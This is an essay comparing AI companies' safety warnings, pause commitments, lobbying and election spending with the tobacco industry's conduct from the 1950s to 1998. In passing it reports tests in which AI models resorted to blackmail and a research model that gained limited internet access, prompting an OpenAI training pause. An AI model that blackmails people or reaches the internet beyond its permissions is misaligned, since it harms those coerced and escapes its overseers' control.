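On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee. William Campbell, president of Philip Morris USA, said that "cigarette smoking is not addictive", according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. He also denied that his company had suppressed a 1983 manuscript about rats that gave themselves nicotine, pointing out that the scientist had published related work. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard said he had looked at the data and "it does not convince me that smoking causes death". The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Henry Waxman, had just said smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year.

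Newspapers soon published internal documents that contradicted the testimony about addiction, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking* recounts. Tobacco chiefs did not acknowledge the dangers under oath until January 1998 (Nautilus, *When Tobacco Execs Finally Admitted That Smoking Kills*, 2026).

By contrast, the leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a television interview in November 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he kept talking about AI's risks because AI companies could otherwise end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which "knew there were dangers" and didn't talk about them.

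These leaders haven't played down the danger of extinction, so the charge of manufacturing doubt fails against them there. But critics have to test that charge separately for each danger, because a company can be frank about extinction and still be evasive about its chatbot's effects on lonely teenagers, which are the subject of the lawsuits by state attorneys general.

### Three readings of the warnings

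The simplest reading is that the warnings are sincere. Amodei says that people can already verify some of his concerns, while others depend on the future. In June 2025 he also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would be an odd position for a company that only wanted to avoid regulation. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which Amodei says "value trust and reliability", so a reputation for caution helps him sell. The warnings alone therefore can't show whether his motives are sincere or commercial, and they could well be both.

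Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings were meant to divert attention from present harms. His evidence is mainly the order of events. A 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them then observed. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

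This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish why the executives spoke. Kayser-Bril attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised it and many academics signed it. The worry is also older than the law it supposedly derailed. Mulgan traces such statements to a gathering in Puerto Rico in 2015, before OpenAI existed. The same objection applies to Philip Ball's claim, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that AI extinction is a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

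Mulgan offers a better version of the distraction argument. To raise capital, AI leaders must say their technology will transform the world, but if it will, private companies are hardly the right bodies to control it. He thinks they escape this contradiction by issuing grave but vague statements, supporting regulation in public, and lobbying against it in private. Unlike a guess about motives, the claim about lobbying can be checked against what companies ask legislators for. If Mulgan is right, AI companies would still resemble tobacco companies in delaying regulation, but they would be doing it by exaggerating distant dangers rather than by denying a present one.

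Other critics accept that the danger is real and complain that the companies carry on anyway. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories object that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds ever more capable successors) "yet races to build it first". They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion, and within a week the statement had over 1,000 signatures (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had signed the centre's earlier statement in 2023.

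The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has long warned of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. They can't all fear the same thing, so the number of signatories is poor evidence of how dangerous Anthropic is. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, runs his own AI company. But anyone can see the contradiction they describe, and it would remain even if every signatory had a bad motive.

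The AI companies' fault is different from that of the tobacco executives in 1994. Telling smokers the truth would have allowed them to quit. But an individual who is told that AI might escape control can do almost nothing about it, because refusing to use a chatbot offers no protection from a disaster caused by someone else's AI. Such a warning is useful mainly if it changes what governments or the companies do.

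### Costly acts and retreats

The companies' sacrifices are therefore better evidence than their statements. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training in August.

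Pausing work puts a company at some disadvantage to its competitors, and these pauses led to specific changes. A tobacco equivalent is hard to find. But the pauses were short, OpenAI decided for itself when to end them, and they interrupted training rather than sales. They are good evidence that the company will respond to an accident, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that hadn't yet caused one.

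Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* hold this against the company. That month Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which its safety work made harder to bear. A respectable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. But every company in a race can say this about the others, and a promise to pause was supposed to bind Anthropic precisely when competition made pausing difficult.

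Anthropic describes the danger vividly, yet it dropped its promise because it found the rule too burdensome to keep. That strengthens at least one part of the remedy claim, that governments shouldn't rely on voluntary rules. It doesn't mean that Anthropic manufactures doubt about the danger.

### What internal documents could show

Internal tobacco documents settled questions that public statements could not. A 1989 planning document written for a major British tobacco company showed that companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing didn't work. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* explains that they promoted the agreements anyway, to keep out binding rules and gain access to governments. The closest AI equivalent would be records of the discussions inside Anthropic before February 2026. These might show executives worrying that a lone pause would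 make the world less safe, or calculating that nobody would punish the company for dropping its commitment to pause.

The memos that discredited the tobacco companies showed that executives privately thought the danger was greater than they admitted. To prove that AI leaders are using warnings of extinction as a distraction, a plaintiff would need evidence that they privately think the danger is smaller than they say, or that someone timed the warnings to weaken the AI Act. Evidence of manufactured doubt would be more like the tobacco memos, for example a study of harm to young users that a company's lawyers kept from publication.

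Such records may not exist by the time anyone asks for them. In 1986 J. K. Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, advised that its parent company should "cease producing information" abroad that would help plaintiffs. By November 2026 AI companies were facing lawsuits too, over loss of control. If an AI company stops producing information that could help plaintiffs, it will have fewer documented failures to disclose.

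## Comparing the industries: tobacco's joint front and AI's open splits

Wells's advice could protect Brown & Williamson only from its own files. If a competitor selling almost the same cigarette had admitted that smoking caused cancer, the admission would have discredited Brown & Williamson's denials, however few documents it kept. The companies therefore had to keep denying it together, and each had to trust the others not to try to win customers by admitting the danger.

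### What the tobacco companies agreed

A cigarette company could win customers by selling a "safer" product, but advertising its filter as protection against cancer would also tell smokers that other brands were dangerous. When the company presidents met in 1953, they agreed that no manufacturer would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the rest, according to trial evidence described in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009). A planning memo from their public relations firm ruled out any claim that filters, toasting or better tobacco made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

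The US government sued nine manufacturers and two of their trade bodies in 1999 under a federal racketeering law. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise to defraud smokers. She found that they had known smoking caused disease while jointly telling the public that the question was open, and that they had also lied about addiction, second-hand smoke and marketing to the young. The appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. But an earlier appeal decision had barred her from making the companies hand over their profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the result as a largely moral victory.

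Kessler concluded that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back less hazardous designs. The companies seem to have departed from their 1953 rule when they later promoted "light" and low-tar brands as less harmful, which she found to be another fraud. But for more than forty years they maintained that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer.

Frontier AI companies openly do what the 1953 agreement forbade. Anthropic published tests in which competitors' models resorted to blackmail, which is roughly like a cigarette company announcing that rival brands caused cancer.

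### How Liggett broke the front

Liggett's president was not among the five whom the appeals court lists at the 1953 meeting, but his company later joined the others and was the first to leave. On 13 March 1996 Bennett LeBow, who controlled Liggett's parent company, announced that he would settle a class action by smokers. Within two days he had also settled with five states. Elliott (1996) reported in *Ligget Settles* that no tobacco company had previously settled a major lawsuit by itself. Liggett promised up to $50 million over 25 years to help people stop smoking.

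Liggett then settled with 22 states in March 1997, and this time it admitted that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry markets cigarettes to children (Los Angeles Times, *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*). It also agreed to help the states' lawyers pursue its competitors. Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, said the deal would help break an "insidious code of silence" (Washington State Attorney General's Office, *precedent setting tobacco settlement announced*). *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* credits LeBow with preparing the way for the industry-wide settlement of 1998. Kessler later found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy and imposed no injunction on it.

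Conscience probably had little to do with Liggett's break from the other tobacco companies. Liggett was the weakest of them financially and had the least to lose, and it broke away only after lawsuits had made staying expensive. It pledged a quarter of its pretax income to the states for 25 years, which PBS calculates would have come to nothing on its 1996 results. A split in an industry is therefore poor evidence of good character, though it can still bring out the truth.

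Liggett's confession was so damaging partly because its cigarettes were much like everyone else's. In 2021 Axios' *Why Big Tech is harder to rein in than tobacco* called Big Tobacco a "relatively stationary target", because the big companies sold roughly the same product year after year. Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon sell widely different products that keep changing. Frontier AI companies' products are more alike than those of the four tech companies, but their models change far faster than cigarettes did.

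This weakens the remedy claim when the remedy is a detailed product rule, which may be out of date before it takes effect. It matters less for a duty to report incidents, which can cover whatever the company sells next. It also makes one company's honesty less useful to the public. Liggett's admission applied to every cigarette brand, but when OpenAI reports that its agents misbehaved, Google can answer, perhaps correctly, that its own models are different.

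### AI money on both sides of an election

In the 2026 US midterm elections, money from the AI industry went to both sides of the argument over regulation. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Most of the table below comes from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The figure for Dario Amodei's personal gift comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

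| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Binding safety rules for frontier AI companies |
| Personal gifts | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | $1 million from Amodei; other sums from Anthropic researchers |
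| Company gifts | None listed from OpenAI | $40 million from Anthropic to an affiliated non-profit |
| November results | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mainly in safe seats | All four Democrats listed won; four of the five Republicans lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, so it shouldn't be counted as campaign spending. Such a gift can still support campaigns indirectly, because if it covers a political group's other costs, more of the other donors' money can go to campaigns.

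By Gage's count on 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million for or against candidates. Opponents of strict regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted tougher rules spent the other $44.4 million. Some of the groups that wanted tougher rules were outside Public First's network, such as the Guardrails Alliance, which drew on AI workers and teachers' unions. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. The candidate spending in Gage's count explains only part of that drop.

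The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November the networks took opposite sides again in Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

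It's hard to tell how many votes the money moved. Democrats gained more than forty House seats, and most Republicans lost regardless of which network had backed them. But the donors' disagreement was real and expensive. OpenAI itself was divided, as some of its staff helped fund Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First, while its president funded the other side. The cigarette companies acted together through a shared research council and trade institute, but an account of AI politics that assumes the same unity can't explain the New York primary.

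### State laws and a national rulebook

The companies had already disagreed over SB 53, a California law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not. In a letter that August, it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, won a seat in Congress in 2026 with Public First's support.

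In asking for less duplication, OpenAI was not denying that AI is dangerous. Anthropic's support for the law also had limits. It thinks transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. That would exempt smaller competitors from the cost but not Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation to crush start-ups.

The two camps are closer on preemption than their campaigns suggest. Leading the Future wants a national law that overrides state laws. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift to Public First's non-profit, it listed among its priorities opposing preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Anthropic would therefore accept preemption if the federal law were strong enough, and the two camps disagree about how strong it has to be.

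In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which showed outsiders what rules the company might accept. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) sets out the main complaints. Evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

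Letting courts block a dangerous model still goes further than anything the cigarette companies volunteered during their joint front. But the bill bears a worrying resemblance to the federal warning label of 1966, a weak national rule that displaced stronger state ones. A company can sincerely support regulation in public and still draft a law that burdens it less than the one its critics want. The leak therefore supports part of Mulgan's charge that AI leaders say one thing in public and lobby for another, though proposing too weak a bill is different from trying to prevent regulation.

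### What rivals still have in common

Companies that disagree about safety rules can want the same things from government in other areas. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups both camps together as "Big AI" and counts more than $180 million in gifts from companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. The total is a fair measure of how much political influence a few rich people can buy, but not of how far they agree, because it includes money spent on opposite sides of the same primary.

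Data centres are a better example of a shared interest. Every frontier AI company depends on them, and in November 2026 voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. If a state government overruled such votes, Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit, whatever they thought of SB 53.

Companies can also copy the same tactics without an agreement, so the conduct claim depends on a joint front only if it alleges a conspiracy. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) quotes a former Facebook executive who told Congress in 2020 that "we took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook". Most of the paper's examples concern social media companies, but AI companies can copy tactics in the same way.

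Birhane and colleagues, researchers at Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon, have tried to map such tactics systematically. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They drew the other 25 from articles researchers had shared in a private forum, a collection deliberately focused on regulation and capture.

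The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. Coding the articles was also difficult. Two people read each one, and before discussing their answers, they marked exactly the same tactics in only 21 of the 100.

News reports are good evidence that a company took a public position or hired a former minister. They can't show how common a tactic is, because editors choose what to print, and they miss most of what happens in private meetings. A count of tactics also can't show whether any of them changed a law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. One of them, Zeerak Talat, adds in The University Network's *Study* that they cannot draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

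Using the study to compare AI with tobacco is also somewhat circular. Birhane and colleagues built their list partly from earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies, so they were bound to find tactics that those industries had used. The study shows that many of these tactics appear in reporting on AI, which is enough to support the milder conduct claim, but it doesn't test whether AI companies coordinate.

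### An alleged agreement to slow down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

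After a long trial, Kessler found that the tobacco companies had agreed to deceive the public about a danger so they could keep selling cigarettes. The subscribers have so far only alleged an agreement, and it was to hold a product back in response to a danger. The tobacco equivalent would be the men at the Plaza Hotel announcing that cigarettes might be deadly and that they all favoured making fewer of them.

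An agreement among AI companies to slow down could be illegal even if its purpose were good, because US antitrust law is generally hostile to competitors who jointly limit what they sell. The companies' motives might also be partly selfish, since a joint slowdown would spare each of them the cost of racing the others. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but would welcome guidance from regulators. A good reason to keep any permission narrow is that companies allowed to meet to discuss the dangers of their products could also agree to keep quiet about some of them.
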